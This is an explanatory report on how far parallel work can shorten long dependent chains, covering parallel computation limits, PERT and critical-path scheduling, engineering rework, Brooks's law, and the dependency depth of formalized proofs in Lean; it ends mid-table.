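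Some interfaces, such as file formats, are decisions that a team can keep to, but a lemma may turn out to be false, and then everything that depends on it needs another proof. Mathematicians also often learn which lemma they need only by trying to prove the theorem, and in that case working out what to state takes up most of the longest chain.

### Starting on guesses

A team can also guess a task's inputs and start the task before they are known. Suppose the baseline run in the research project only determines which of two settings the main experiment should use. The theory is finished after day 8 and the baseline run after day 9, so two people can start the main experiment on day 9, one with each setting. When the baseline run finishes that evening, they abandon the version with the wrong setting. The project ends after 18 days instead of 19, but takes one extra day of work. Guessing cannot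 save more time here, because the chain through the reading and the theory already takes 18 days.

If the team tries every possible outcome, one of its guesses must be right. Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, describe this method for programs with very little memory. While some processors run the first half of the program, others run the second half from every state the machine could be in at the midpoint. When the first half ends, the machine keeps the run that started from the state the first half reached. Processors can split each half again, which shortens the chain further.

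If a team does all the steps at once, preparing a version of each step for every earlier result it might depend on, the total work depends on how much information passes from one step to the next. Take a chain of ten one-month steps, each with two possible outcomes. If each step depends only on the outcome of the step just before it, the team needs one version of the first step and two of each of the others. That makes 19 months of work, which can all be done in parallel in one month. If each step depends on all the earlier outcomes, the last step alone needs 512 versions and the whole chain needs 1,023. Research usually resembles the second case, and its steps tend to have far more than two possible outcomes.

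Pursuing only the most likely outcome takes less work. If each guess is right nine times out of ten, all nine guesses in the chain are right about 39% of the time. Otherwise the team has to redo everything after the first wrong guess. The discarded work doesn't delay the project if the people who did it would otherwise have been idle.

A team can also guess which approach will succeed, instead of guessing the result of a step. This is trial parallelism. Suppose there are ten approaches, each taking a month to try, and exactly one works. If one person tries them in random order, the right one is equally likely to come at any position, so the search takes 5.5 months on average. Ten people trying all of them at once need one month. The average speedup is therefore 5.5 rather than ten, and the ten people do up to ten months of work instead of an average of 5.5. Language models can work this way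 too, by producing many answers to the same question at once.

The example assumes that a failed approach gives no information about the others. If the first failure always revealed which approach was right, trying them in series would take one month with probability 1/10 and two months otherwise, or 1.9 months on average. Trial parallelism would then save less than a month on average.

It also assumes that the right approach is among the ten. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (2026), Gasarch discusses how many colours the plane needs so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points. When Gasarch heard that OpenAI had ruled out five colours as well, he assumed that it had searched cleverly for a larger network. The proof instead shows that any five-colouring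 would lead to another whose colour regions are well-behaved in a certain sense, and that no such colouring exists. Gasarch concluded that searching had reached its limits. If so, more machines searching for networks would not have helped.

### Recurrences that parallel work barely speeds up

Some chains can be shortened even though every step uses the result of the one before. A bank balance with a different interest rate and deposit each year follows the rule xᵢ₊₁ = aᵢxᵢ + bᵢ. Two years are equivalent to a single rule of the same kind, which multiplies the balance by a₂a₁ and adds a₂b₁ + b₂. Processors can therefore combine the yearly rules in pairs, then combine the resulting rules in pairs, until one rule is left. For 1,024 years, this takes ten rounds of two steps each, plus two steps to apply the final rule to the opening balance, for a total of 22 steps instead of 2,048.

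The trick fails with a rule such as xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ² + c, because two rounds combined give a polynomial of degree 4 instead of another quadratic. Three rounds give degree 8, and n rounds give degree 2ⁿ. A single addition, multiplication or division can at most double the degree, so n rounds need at least n steps on any number of processors. One processor doing the rounds in order takes 2n steps, so no reorganization can make this calculation more than twice as fast. In 1976 H. T. Kung proved more generally that if the rule is a ratio of polynomials with degree above one, parallelism speeds up the calculation by at most a constant factor, however many rounds there are.

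A polynomial of low degree, by contrast, always allows a short chain. Brent later compared his theorem with a 1983 result by Leslie Valiant and colleagues, which shows that if one processor can evaluate a polynomial of degree d in n steps, then on the order of n³d⁶ processors can do it in a number of steps proportional to (log d)(log n + log d). Ignoring constant factors, a polynomial of degree 10 that takes one processor 1,000 steps would take 10¹⁵ processors about 44 (this text's own arithmetic).

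Kung's theorem is one of the few real lower limits on the span of a problem, but it holds for a model that allows only arithmetic steps. By Kung's argument, 1,024 rounds of the recurrence xᵢ₊₁ = 2xᵢ² − 1 need at least 1,024 such steps. Since 2cos²θ − 1 equals cos 2θ, a starting value of cos θ gives a final value of cos(2¹⁰²⁴θ). A machine that could also compute cosines and their inverses in one step would therefore need only about a dozen steps, ten of them to calculate 2¹⁰²⁴ by repeated squaring, though it would have to work with very many digits.

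### Problems that seem inherently sequential

For most problems nobody has a proof like Kung's, so computer scientists rely on weaker evidence. They call a problem highly parallel, and place it in the class NC, if a number of processors polynomial in the input size n can solve it in time polynomial in log n. The class P contains the problems that a single processor can solve in polynomial time. A problem in P is P-complete if a highly parallel solution to it would yield one for every other problem in P.

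Evaluating a circuit of logic gates is P-complete. A circuit differs from a formula, which Spira's and Brent's methods handle well, only in that it can use the same intermediate result many times. Turning a circuit into a formula means copying each result wherever it is used. If each gate in a chain of ten uses the previous result twice, the formula contains 1,024 copies of the first input, and each further gate doubles that number.

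Greenlaw and colleagues believe that P-complete problems are inherently sequential, and give three kinds of evidence. Known methods for speeding up arbitrary programs achieve little, the methods that give large speedups work only for very restricted programs, and some natural approaches provably fail. They also note that the best parallel algorithms often look nothing like the best sequential ones. For example, a parallel algorithm can sort n items by comparing every pair at the same time and counting how many items are smaller than each one, which gives its final position. This is a slow way to sort on one processor, but with n² processors it takes time proportional to log n. At the time they wrote, compilers that automatically rearranged existing programs usually sped them up by a factor of 5 to 10, and rarely by as much as 50.

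No one has shown that P and NC differ. In September 2026, *Top-Down Lower Bounds for All Depths* (2026) still listed P ≠ NC¹, which would be easier to prove, among the goals that its methods might eventually help reach. Long-held assumptions of this kind are not secure either. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which limits how fast any algorithm can solve certain logical puzzles, had been a standard assumption for about 30 years when OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its models had disproved it, as Science Official reported in *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026). A known method may also look sequential only because nobody has found a better one. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (2026) concerns a task whose known algorithm appeared inherently sequential in several respects, so the task might have been as hard to parallelize as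 any in P. A new algorithm then led to a proof of a related theorem in a much more restricted logical system.

A proof that P and NC differ would rule out solving P-complete problems in time polynomial in log n with a feasible number of processors. It would still leave room for large speedups, such as cutting the time from n² steps to n, which is a millionfold speedup for an input of size one million.

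The strongest recent lower bounds concern work and imply little about span. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Aaronson describes proofs released by Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026 that the permanent, a relative of the determinant, has no arithmetic circuits of polynomial size. Anthropic's lower bound on the number of operations for an n × n matrix is exponential in (log n)^(4/3). If the longest chain leading to a result has d two-input steps, the result depends on fewer than 2ᵈ operations, so the span must grow at least in proportion to (log n)^(4/3) (this text's own arithmetic). This raises the known limit on span only slightly, because the matrix has n² entries and the argument about adding eight numbers already gives a limit proportional to log n.

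### Arbitrary computations with enormous numbers of processors

An unlimited number of processors can speed up any computation on the standard machine models. Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa showed that a parallel machine with shared memory can reproduce T steps of a Turing machine, the standard model of a sequential computer, in time proportional to √T. A Turing machine reads and writes one cell of a tape at a time, so in √T steps it cannot move more than √T cells. The processors again start on every possible guess, by building a table with an entry for every possible content of the stretch of tape within that distance. Each entry gives the state of the machine √T steps later. The processors then look up about √T entries, one after another.

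The method would reduce a million steps to roughly a thousand, apart from constant factors. But the table would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, a number with 302 digits, and about as many processors to fill it (our calculation). For circuits, where each gate has a limited number of inputs, the best general result that Greenlaw and colleagues report reduces T to about T/log T, and it also takes an exponential number of processors. They know of only constant-factor gains with a feasible number of processors.

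Mak (1993), in *Are Parallel Machines Always Faster Than Sequential Machines?*, extended such results to machines with other kinds of memory. His parallel machines guess the sequential machine's state at some later time, then continue from the guess while checking it. In his thesis, *The power of parallel time* (1995), he concluded that no computable function is "inherently not parallelizable". This does not contradict Kung, whose model treats numbers as indivisible, so that no processor can look up their digits in a table. It also does not contradict the belief about P-complete problems, which concerns a feasible number of processors.

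Using less memory would reduce the number of states to guess, but a recent theorem that saves memory does not shorten the chain when combined with the standard way of making a program parallel. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proves that a machine can reproduce t steps of a Turing machine with memory proportional to √(t log t), a large improvement on a result that had stood for 50 years. The standard method turns a program that uses s bits of memory into a parallel one that takes about s² steps. With s = √(t log t), that is about t log t steps, which is more than the original t (this report's own arithmetic).

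### Why none of this limits a research question

Complexity theory deals with families of problems whose inputs grow without limit. For example, *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the work of multiplying two n × n matrices grows essentially as n^(9/4). This rules out any method whose work grows more slowly. But a single question, such as whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, can be answered in one step by a program that prints the answer. The hard part is finding out which program that is, and no theorem states how long this must take.

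The limits on adding numbers and on nonlinear recurrences both depend on a fixed list of permitted operations, which a research question does not have. A mathematician may bring in a concept from another field, much as using the cosine reduced a thousand steps to a dozen, and nobody can list all such concepts in advance.

Finished research also tends to get shorter when others look at it. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved in eight pages that Landau–Siegel zeros, a long-standing obstacle in number theory, do not exist. 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026) reports that Bryce Kerr cut the proof to six pages and Ben Green to five. Page counts measure length rather than depth, but they show that the first recorded route was not the shortest. Nothing in the theory rules out someone writing the five-page version on the first day.

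Recorded spans are still evidence of how long people needed with the ideas they had. A firm lower limit on the span has to come from something that every route to the result shares, usually a process that takes a fixed time. Finding out whether patients who take a drug have fewer strokes over five years takes five years, however many researchers work on it. If the researchers only need to know whether the drug works, they might find out in a month by using a blood test that reliably predicts strokes.

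## Engineering projects with uncertain durations and repeated work

In the examples so far, the planner knew every task and how long it would take. The planner of a real project has to estimate the span from guesses about durations, and the team may have to repeat some tasks. Engineers have made such estimates since the 1950s, so there are many plans to compare with what happened.

### Paying to shorten the critical path

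The critical path method uses the forward and backward passes to find the jobs without slack, and then works out which of them are worth paying to shorten. Kelley and Walker gave each job a normal duration, at which it costs least, and a crash duration, the shortest possible at any price. They assumed that the cost rises linearly as the job is shortened from one to the other. Starting with every job at its normal duration, the method repeatedly shortens the critical jobs that save time most cheaply, until the project cannot get any shorter.

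Suppose that shortening a task in the seven-task research project by one day costs $500 for the data collection, $600 for the code, $800 for the baseline run, $900 for the theory and $1,500 for the main experiment, and that nobody can speed up the reading or the write-up. Saving the first day costs $500, because only the chain through the data collection takes 19 days. All three chains then take 18 days, so saving a second day means shortening all of them. The cheapest way is to shorten the main experiment, which is on every chain, for $1,500, three times the cost of the first day. Shortening the baseline run and the theory together would also work, but would cost $1,700.

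DuPont first tested the method on the construction of a $10 million chemical plant, which six engineers divided into 393 jobs. They calculated that the company could finish two months early at no extra cost, although Kelley and Walker thought this might only reflect a generous original estimate. Finishing another two months earlier would add just 1% to the variable direct cost, because only about 10% of the jobs were critical. DuPont did not run the project on this schedule, so it never tested these savings. At its Louisville works, however, the average maintenance shutdown fell from 125 hours to 93 after the planners adopted the method.

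If the critical jobs in the plant formed a single chain and took as long on average as the others, the work's parallelism was about 10 (this text's own arithmetic). A large shortage of workers can also cause a fairly small delay. In one case Kelley and Walker describe, the schedule required 27 mechanics and only eight were available, but rearranging the work for eight lengthened the critical path by only about 20%.

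### Three estimates for every task

Fixed durations suited construction, but the US Navy was working with about 3,000 contractors and agencies to develop something nobody had built before, the submarine-launched Polaris missile. In January 1958 its Special Projects Office began work on PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. The office's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) explains that engineers thought the only realistic estimate for research and development was a range of times.

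PERT asks the people doing each task for three figures: an optimistic time a, a most likely time M and a pessimistic time b, which perhaps one similar task in a hundred would exceed. It then calculates

average = (a + 4M + b)/6

standard deviation = (b − a)/6

A task that will probably take four weeks, but could take as few as two or as many as twelve, has an average duration of (2 + 16 + 12)/6 = 5 weeks and a standard deviation of 1.7 weeks. The average is longer than the most likely time because the task could finish up to eight weeks late but at most two weeks early.

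The Navy's team derived the first formula by fitting a curve, the beta distribution, to the three estimates and simplifying the result. They admitted they had chosen this curve by intuition because they lacked data, and they planned to adjust the weights as real durations came in.

PERT estimates the finishing date from the chain of activities with the longest total average duration. It adds up the averages and the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) along that chain and treats the total duration as normally distributed. In the report's worked example, the final event has an average date of week 92 and a standard deviation of about six weeks, so the project has a 5% chance of meeting its scheduled date of week 82.

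### Why average durations give too short a span

PERT's calculation gives a date that is too early, even if every estimate is right. If two independent parallel tasks each take 10 or 20 days with equal chance, each averages 15 days, so PERT allows 15 days for both. But both finish in 10 days only a quarter of the time. Otherwise at least one takes 20 days, so the pair takes 17.5 days on average. With ten such tasks, at least one almost always takes 20 days.

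The error can be much larger for tasks with no firm upper limit on their duration. Suppose a task still averages 15 days, but its chance of finishing in the next hour is the same however long it has already taken. This might be true of a search for an idea or a software fault.

| Independent tasks, all needed | Estimate from averages (days) | Average if each takes 10 or 20 days | Average if each has a constant chance of finishing |
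|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 15 | 19.99 | 43.9 |
| 100 | 15 | 20 | 77.8 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 20 | 146.8 |

Adding parallel tasks to a project can therefore lengthen its expected span, even if no new task waits for an old one and there are enough workers for all of them. Uncertain durations also reduce the gain from dividing up the work. If one person does ten tasks that each take one or two days with equal chance, they need 15 days on average. Ten people need almost two days on average, because they have to wait for the slowest task, so they finish about 7.5 times as fast rather than ten times.

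Möhring (2012), in *D. Ray Fulkerson and Project Scheduling*, gives a short proof that calculating a project's span from average task durations never overestimates its expected span. Whatever the durations turn out to be, the project takes at least as long as the chain of tasks that was longest in the plan. Its average duration is therefore at least the average length of that chain, which is the planner's estimate. The estimate equals the average duration only if that chain is certain to be the longest.

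In the research project, suppose that the theory takes either three or nine days with equal chance, instead of six. If it takes three, the main experiment still has to wait for the baseline run, and the project ends after 19 days. If it takes nine, the theory finishes on day 11 and delays the main experiment, even though it was not on the planned critical path, and the project takes 21 days. The expected span is 20 days, although every task has the same average duration as before.

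The Navy's team knew about this problem. They calculated that two parallel tasks, each expected to take a year with a standard deviation of a month, would together take about twelve and a half months, and guessed that their method might put the whole programme's dates a couple of months too early. Kelley and Walker criticized PERT for the same bias. *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis*, published in 1966, adds that the approximation can identify the wrong critical path. Decades later, Ballesteros-Pérez, Larsen and González-Cruz complained that people who study late projects often blame poor planning and control but rarely the scheduling techniques.

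*Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks* (Fulkerson, 1962) offers a partial remedy. Its method goes through the project in order and, wherever several tasks meet, calculates the average time at which the last of them finishes. For the two tasks of 10 or 20 days, this gives the correct 17.5 days. In larger projects the result can still be too low, because the method carries only an average forward from each meeting point, but it is never worse than PERT's. Möhring reports a later proof that calculating the exact probability of finishing by a given date is so hard that a fast general method is very unlikely to exist. Planners can instead simulate the project thousands of times with randomly drawn durations.

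These examples all assume that the tasks vary independently. If the same bad weather makes both tasks take 20 days, and good weather lets both finish in 10, the pair averages 15 days and the estimate is correct. A shared cause of delay makes the finishing date less certain but reduces the bias.

Parallel attempts at the same task have the opposite effect, because the team waits only for the first to succeed. The Navy's report mentions such alternatives and notes that the calculation then needs the shortest time instead of the longest. Two independent attempts at a task of 10 or 20 days take 12.5 days on average. A large workforce can use this trial parallelism to offset the delays from subtask parallelism. With one team on each of ten such tasks, the last task finishes after almost 20 days on average. Using five times as many teams, with five on each task, reduces the average to 12.7 days.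 This works only if the delays come from the particular attempt, such as a failed batch or a bad guess, and not from a difficulty that every team will meet.

Brent's theorem holds for every possible outcome of random durations, so it also holds on average, provided S is the average span and not the span of the average durations. Skutella and Uetz (2005), in *Stochastic Machine Scheduling with Precedence Constraints*, note that Graham's factor of 2 − 1/P also applies to expected finishing times.

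### Work that goes back to an earlier stage

PERT does not allow loops. If three activities each need the results of the other two, the Navy's report suggests combining them into one activity, or planning in more detail so that only the coordination between them is shared. Designers often meet such loops. For example, the shape of a car part and the process for manufacturing it depend on each other.

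Donald Steward's design structure matrix records these loops. It has a row and a column for each task, and a mark shows that the task in that row needs information from the task in that column. The planner looks for an order of tasks in which every mark is below the diagonal, so that each task uses only the results of earlier ones. If such an order exists, the matrix describes an ordinary dependency graph. If not, the planner groups the tasks that depend on one another into the smallest possible blocks.

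Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues (1993), in *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development*, reorder an example with twelve tasks and are left with one block of four tasks and one of three. Treating each block as a single task would leave seven tasks in an order PERT can use, but they object that this hides the real design problems. A NASA project to design a spacecraft antenna had over 50 tasks, and its blocks contained five to 20 tasks each.

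To start work inside a block, the team has to guess a result it does not yet have. Eppinger and colleagues recommend beginning with the task whose missing information is easiest to predict. If the guess is good enough, the team goes through the block once; otherwise, it has to repeat some of the work.

Suppose that two tasks of ten days each follow one another, and a review at the end sends both back with probability one half. Call the expected time E. The first round takes 20 days, and half the time the team is then back where it started, so

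E = 20 + E/2

and E is 40 days, twice what the plan says. One time in eight, three rounds are not enough and the project takes more than 60 days. Drawing each repetition as a new task removes the loop, so every run still has a work and a span, but nobody knows in advance how many tasks there will be. Extra workers do not help, because each round waits for the review of the one before.

Better first attempts shorten the expected time. If the work fails review only a quarter of the time, the expected time is 20/(1 − 1/4) ≈ 26.7 days. To save as much time without improving the first attempt, the team would have to do every task in two thirds of its original time.

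Rework also makes the averaging problem worse. If a product has ten parts, each with such a loop, and different teams work on them at the same time, each part takes 40 days on average, but the last part to finish takes about 95 days on average. A plan that included neither loops nor random durations would give 20 days.

Smith and Eppinger (1997) generalize the two-task loop in *A Predictive Model of Sequential Iteration in Engineering Design*. Each task has a fixed duration, and a matrix gives the probability that finishing one task will require repeating another. They use these durations and probabilities to calculate the expected duration of the whole block when only one task is in progress at a time. *An analytical approach to estimate the expected duration and variance for* (2015) covers projects that mix sequential and parallel tasks.

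*Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration* uses a different model, in which all the coupled tasks are in progress at once, and applies it to the development of a car's brake system. In this model, the matrix shows how much rework each task creates for the others. For example, two tasks might each take ten days, with each day spent on one creating 0.4 days of rework on the other. After the first ten days, each team has four days of rework, then 1.6 days, and so on, for a total of 10/(1 − 0.4) = 16.7 days. With a third task coupled in the same way, each team receives rework from two others, so every round takes 0.8 times as long as the last and the total is 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 days. With a fourth, the factor is 1.2, so the rework grows each round and the project never ends.

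In this model, working in parallel on more tightly coupled parts can make the job impossible to finish. Engineers can remedy this by weakening the coupling, for example by agreeing on interfaces first so that a change in one part no longer affects the rest.

### Adding people to a late project

Managers often respond to delays by adding staff. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Existing staff must train the newcomers, and a larger team spends more of its time communicating. Some tasks also cannot be divided, as the span law implies.

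Whether training delays a project depends on how much work remains. Suppose that five programmers need another R months and a manager adds five more. In the first month the newcomers produce nothing and take up half of their colleagues' time, so the team does 2.5 months' worth of work. After that it does ten months' worth every month. The remaining work therefore takes

1 + (5R − 2.5)/10 = 0.75 + R/2 months

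If the original team needed four more months, the larger team needs 2.75. If the original team needed only one more month, the larger team needs 1.25, so adding people delays the project, as Brooks said. Both teams take the same time when the original team needs 1.5 more months.

Communication limits the team's size even if the project will last for years. Five people form 10 pairs, and ten people form 45. If every pair talks for an hour a week, each member of a team of ten spends nine hours a week talking, and each member of a team of 41 spends an entire 40-hour week. Large organizations avoid this by dividing people into groups and limiting what the groups need to discuss, which again requires stable interfaces.

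Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick tested Brooks's argument in 1989 with a computer simulation of software projects. Adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later. That agrees with the example above, but the result depends on what they assumed about training and communication.

Studies of open-source projects disagree on whether output per developer rises or falls as teams grow. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014) found that doubling the number of active developers typically multiplied output by about 2.5. Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2016) examined 58 projects, with more than 580,000 recorded changes by over 30,000 developers, and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. Neither study measured whether adding developers to late projects delayed them further. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since volunteers may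 join a project because it is already progressing quickly.

On a building site, people also get in one another's way. Kelley and Walker point out that a job might suit ten men but have room for only five, and they added an allowance for congestion when they estimated crash costs. DuPont's regular schedulers had not accounted for working space at the $10 million plant, so they planned to bring in workers faster than the site could take them and had to cut back after construction began.

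### Comparing plans with finished projects

In *Duration and Cost Variability of Construction Activities*, Ballesteros-Pérez, Sanz-Ablanedo and colleagues compared the planned and actual durations of more than 5,000 activities in 101 construction projects. On average, the activities did not finish late, but whole projects were still delayed, mainly because of the large variation between activities. This is what one would expect if each stage has to wait for the slowest of several tasks.

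Some of this delay is predictable from the schedule. *Critical Duration Index*, by González-Cruz, Ballesteros-Pérez and colleagues, proposes an index that uses only the information in an ordinary schedule to estimate how likely a project is to end late, and by how much on average. In tests on 4,100 artificial projects and 108 real ones, it did better than the only other such index they had found.

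Delays can also spread from a task to the tasks that depend on it. *Uncovering the fragility of large-scale engineering project networks* (2020) used data from 14 large projects to test whether tasks deviated more from the plan when more of their immediate predecessors had deviated. It found that deviations cluster and can spread further downstream. But neighbouring tasks may share a contractor or supplier, which could explain part of the clustering.

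*Activity networks determine project performance* (Vazquez, Pozzana and colleagues, 2022) compared detailed schedules from 77 real projects, whose budgets totalled over $10 billion, to a model that grows an artificial schedule by repeatedly duplicating and splitting activities. In both, larger schedules had a smaller share of their activities on the critical path. The number of delayed activities agreed with percolation theory, which describes how something spreads through a network. Delays also occurred outside the planned critical path.

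Critical activities make up a smaller share of larger projects, so if they take about as long as other activities, parallelism increases with project size. A schedule with 10% of its activities on a single critical path has a parallelism of about 10, and one with 1% has a parallelism of about 100. Large projects can then use many more workers than small ones. But they also have more chains of activities that could take longer than the planned critical path, so the planned span predicts the finishing date less reliably.

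*Local network growth* (2026), which builds on this research, suggests that the critical path may be the wrong thing to watch in complex schedules. This is reasonable advice about the path drawn at the start, because nobody knows in advance which chain of tasks will turn out to be the longest. The span law still holds, since every finished project has a longest chain. *Critical Path Management*, guidance from the US government's audit office (GAO), tells managers to recalculate the path after every status update, because tasks run late, finish early or happen out of order.

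The finishing dates of large projects also vary widely. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (Vazquez, 2023) derives a formula for delays in construction projects. If the delays of individual activities follow a lognormal distribution, with many small delays and a few very large ones, the probability that the whole project is at most z days late is exp(−z_c/z). The constant z_c sets the scale of the delay and grows as the number of activities to the power 0.2. A project with 32 times as many activities therefore has delays about twice as long, if the longest activity and the distribution of durations stay the same. The formula also implies that one project in ten is delayed by at least 6.6 times the median delay (both figures were calculated for this report). An estimate of the span should therefore be a range with a long upper tail, based on delays in similar finished projects rather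 than on the critical path in the plan.

None of these calculations can include tasks that nobody has thought of. By the spring of 1958, a few months after engineers began planning DuPont's chemical plant, design changes and a decision to do more of the work in-house had altered about 40% of the plan. The engineers needed only a tenth of the original effort to update it, so they could re-estimate the span whenever the project changed.

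## Measuring the depth of mathematical proofs

Formalizing mathematics means writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. Each step has to name any earlier result it relies on, so the computer keeps a record of which results depend on which, whereas the engineers who planned DuPont's chemical plant had to work out the dependencies between jobs themselves. This record makes formalized mathematics the clearest source of data on long chains of dependent work, although the data describe finished proofs and not the search for them.

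Each task in these graphs is a declaration, a named piece of code that is usually a theorem or a definition. It must come after every other declaration it names. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the rule a + (b + c) = b + (a + c) for natural numbers, whose proof uses eight other declarations. A mathematician would cite two of them, the commutativity and associativity of addition. The other six specify how equality works and which kind of addition the plus sign stands for.

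Each declaration belongs to a source file, or module. A file starts with a list of the files it imports, and it can use only what they make available, so the files form a second, coarser graph.

A blueprint is a graph that people draw before they write the proofs. It lists the definitions and theorems a project needs, in ordinary mathematical language, and shows which ones depend on which, so that contributors can choose what to work on. *LeanArchitect* (Zhu, Monticone and colleagues, 2026) compared several hand-drawn blueprints with the finished code and found mistakes. In a project on Brownian motion, a missing arrow made one lemma look unused, and the blueprint for Carleson's theorem on Fourier series included a result that the proof did not need.

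Their tool takes the arrows from the code instead, which can also expose errors in the mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao noticed that an AI-generated proof of one lemma used none of the lemmas around it. The proof was valid, but it proved a different statement from the one the project needed.

### Declarations and files in Mathlib

Mathlib is the largest library of mathematics in Lean. On 2 February 2026 it contained 308,129 declarations in 7,563 files, with 8.4 million dependencies between the declarations. Li and colleagues found that the declaration graph has a depth of 84 and the file graph a depth of 153. The file graph's depth is the number of imports along its longest chain, which therefore contains 154 files.

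Grouping declarations into files makes the longest chain longer because a file has to wait for the whole of every file it imports, including the parts it does not use. For example, suppose one file contains theorem A. A second file contains theorem B, which uses A, and theorem C, which uses nothing. A third file contains theorem D, which uses C. The chain of files has three members, but no chain of declarations has more than two. This probably happens often in Mathlib, because the median import uses only 1.6% of the declarations in the imported file.

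The longest chain of files runs from a utility for checking code, through logic, topology and measure theory, to a file about prime numbers in arithmetic progressions. The utility contributes nothing to the mathematics, but every other file in the chain depends on it.

About 17.5% of the imports are redundant, because the file would get the same material through its other imports. Removing them leaves the depth unchanged, as it would in any graph, because a redundant import bypasses at least one other file and so can't be part of a longest chain. The unchanged depth therefore doesn't show that the long chains reflect logical necessity, although Li and colleagues take it as a sign that they do.

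Another of their figures is unreliable. They report that the critical path for compiling Mathlib goes through 161 files, and that unlimited parallelism would speed up compilation by a factor of 7,563/161, which they give as 22.4. The quotient is about 47, and a graph with 154 layers cannot contain a chain of 161 files. Even a correct quotient would equal the speedup only if every file took equally long to compile.

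The depth of 84 is also uncertain. *Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) measured the longest chain of declarations in the same library and found a depth of about 300. The difference may arise because its graph has more points, 463,661, as it includes items that Lean generates automatically. Growth of the library cannot explain the difference, since the paper used an older version, from October 2025.

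Leaving out such items can break a chain. If a theorem uses a generated item that uses a lemma, a graph without the generated item may have no arrow between the lemma and the theorem. This is a likely explanation, though nobody appears to have tested it. If the figure of 300 is right, chains of declarations are about twice as long as chains of files, and the surprising result disappears.

### A chain of 459 declarations

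A library contains many separate theorems, so we can learn little from its longest chain about how much of the work on a single theorem people can do in parallel. The best data on a single theorem come from the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to its proof, which is spread over hundreds of papers and books. In *FORMATHEORIA*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to formalize major parts of the proof in about seven months, up to a result called the Bender–Suzuki theorem.

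This theorem depends on 30,298 of the project's declarations, not counting those in Mathlib. Nie and colleagues define the depth of a declaration as the number of arrows in the longest chain below it. The Bender–Suzuki theorem has depth 458, so its longest chain contains 459 declarations. The Feit–Thompson theorem, another major result in the project, has depth 430.

Most declarations are far shallower, with a median depth of 2. If every declaration took one step and there were unlimited workers, a declaration of depth 0 could be finished in the first step, one of depth 1 in the second, and so on. The percentiles that Nie and colleagues report then give the following timetable:

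| Steps completed | Share of declarations finished |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 3 | at least 50% |
| 39 | 90% |
| 170 | 95% |
| 379 | 99% |
| 459 | 100% |

The last 5% of the declarations take 289 of the 459 steps, with about five in progress at a time. Over the whole job, the parallelism is 30,298/459, or about 66. No team could finish in fewer than 459 steps. By Brent's theorem, a greedy team of 66 workers would need at most 911 steps, and one of 1,000 would need at most 489 (this report's own arithmetic).

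The same calculation for Mathlib gives very different results, depending on what counts as a task:

| Graph | Tasks | Tasks in the longest chain | Parallelism if every task takes equally long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib, declarations | 308,129 | 84 | about 3,700 |
| Mathlib, including generated items | 463,661 | about 300 | about 1,500 |
| Mathlib, files | 7,563 | 154 | about 49 |
| Bender–Suzuki theorem, project declarations | 30,298 | 459 | about 66 |

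The figures in the last column were calculated for this report. The first two figures are high partly because Mathlib is a collection of jobs, like the hundred copies of the seven-task research project. By contrast, every declaration in the last row contributes to a single theorem.

The Bender–Suzuki graph is especially narrow between depths 342 and 360, with exactly one declaration at each depth. These 19 declarations must form a single path, because a longest chain from the theorem visits every depth exactly once. Nie and colleagues suspect that the 19 are a nearly serial part of the proof, but a footnote incorrectly states that the number of declarations at each depth does not prove that they form a single path.

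To see why, take a longest chain and number its declarations from 0, for the theorem itself, to 458.

1. Declaration number i has a depth of at least 458 − i, because the rest of the chain below it contains that many arrows.
2. Its depth cannot be greater. Otherwise, someone could follow the chain from the theorem down to this declaration and then continue along a longer route, which would give a chain of more than 458 arrows.
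3. Its depth is therefore exactly 458 − i, so the chain contains one declaration of each depth from 458 down to 0.

The chain must go through any declaration that is the only one at its depth. It therefore goes through all 19 in order, and each directly uses the next one down.

The argument also works for a longest chain that starts from any other declaration, so every declaration with a depth above 360 depends on all 19. In the timetable with unlimited workers, one worker would complete these 19 in steps 343 to 361 while the others sat idle, because all the shallower declarations would already be finished and none of the deeper ones could start. The project's records link this stretch to a few numbered equations, (13.6) to (13.12), in a book by Thomas Peterfalvi on the Feit–Thompson theorem.

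### Checking, formalizing and discovering

These timetables assume that a declaration has to wait until the declarations it uses are complete, including their proofs. Whether this is true depends on the task, which may be checking a finished proof, writing a proof formally or discovering one.

A computer can check all the declarations of a finished proof at the same time, just as different people could check the lines of a propositional proof. If every check succeeds, the theorem is proved, because the dependency graph has no loops, so no result can support itself. The span of checking is then the time taken by the slowest single check, however deep the graph is.

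Lean does not reach this limit, because it processes a file only after the files it imports. Rebuilding the repository used in Nie and colleagues' experiments takes more than 30 minutes, and some single files take several minutes. Parallel checking can still save a lot of time. Li and colleagues cite work by Fabian Huch and Makarius Wenzel, who built a large archive of proofs more than a hundred times faster by running the build in parallel.

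Formalizing a known proof takes longer, because people or AI systems have to write every statement and every proof. Li and colleagues sorted Mathlib's dependencies by where they occur:

| Where the other declaration is used | Share of dependencies |
|---|---|
| Only in the proof | 43.9% |
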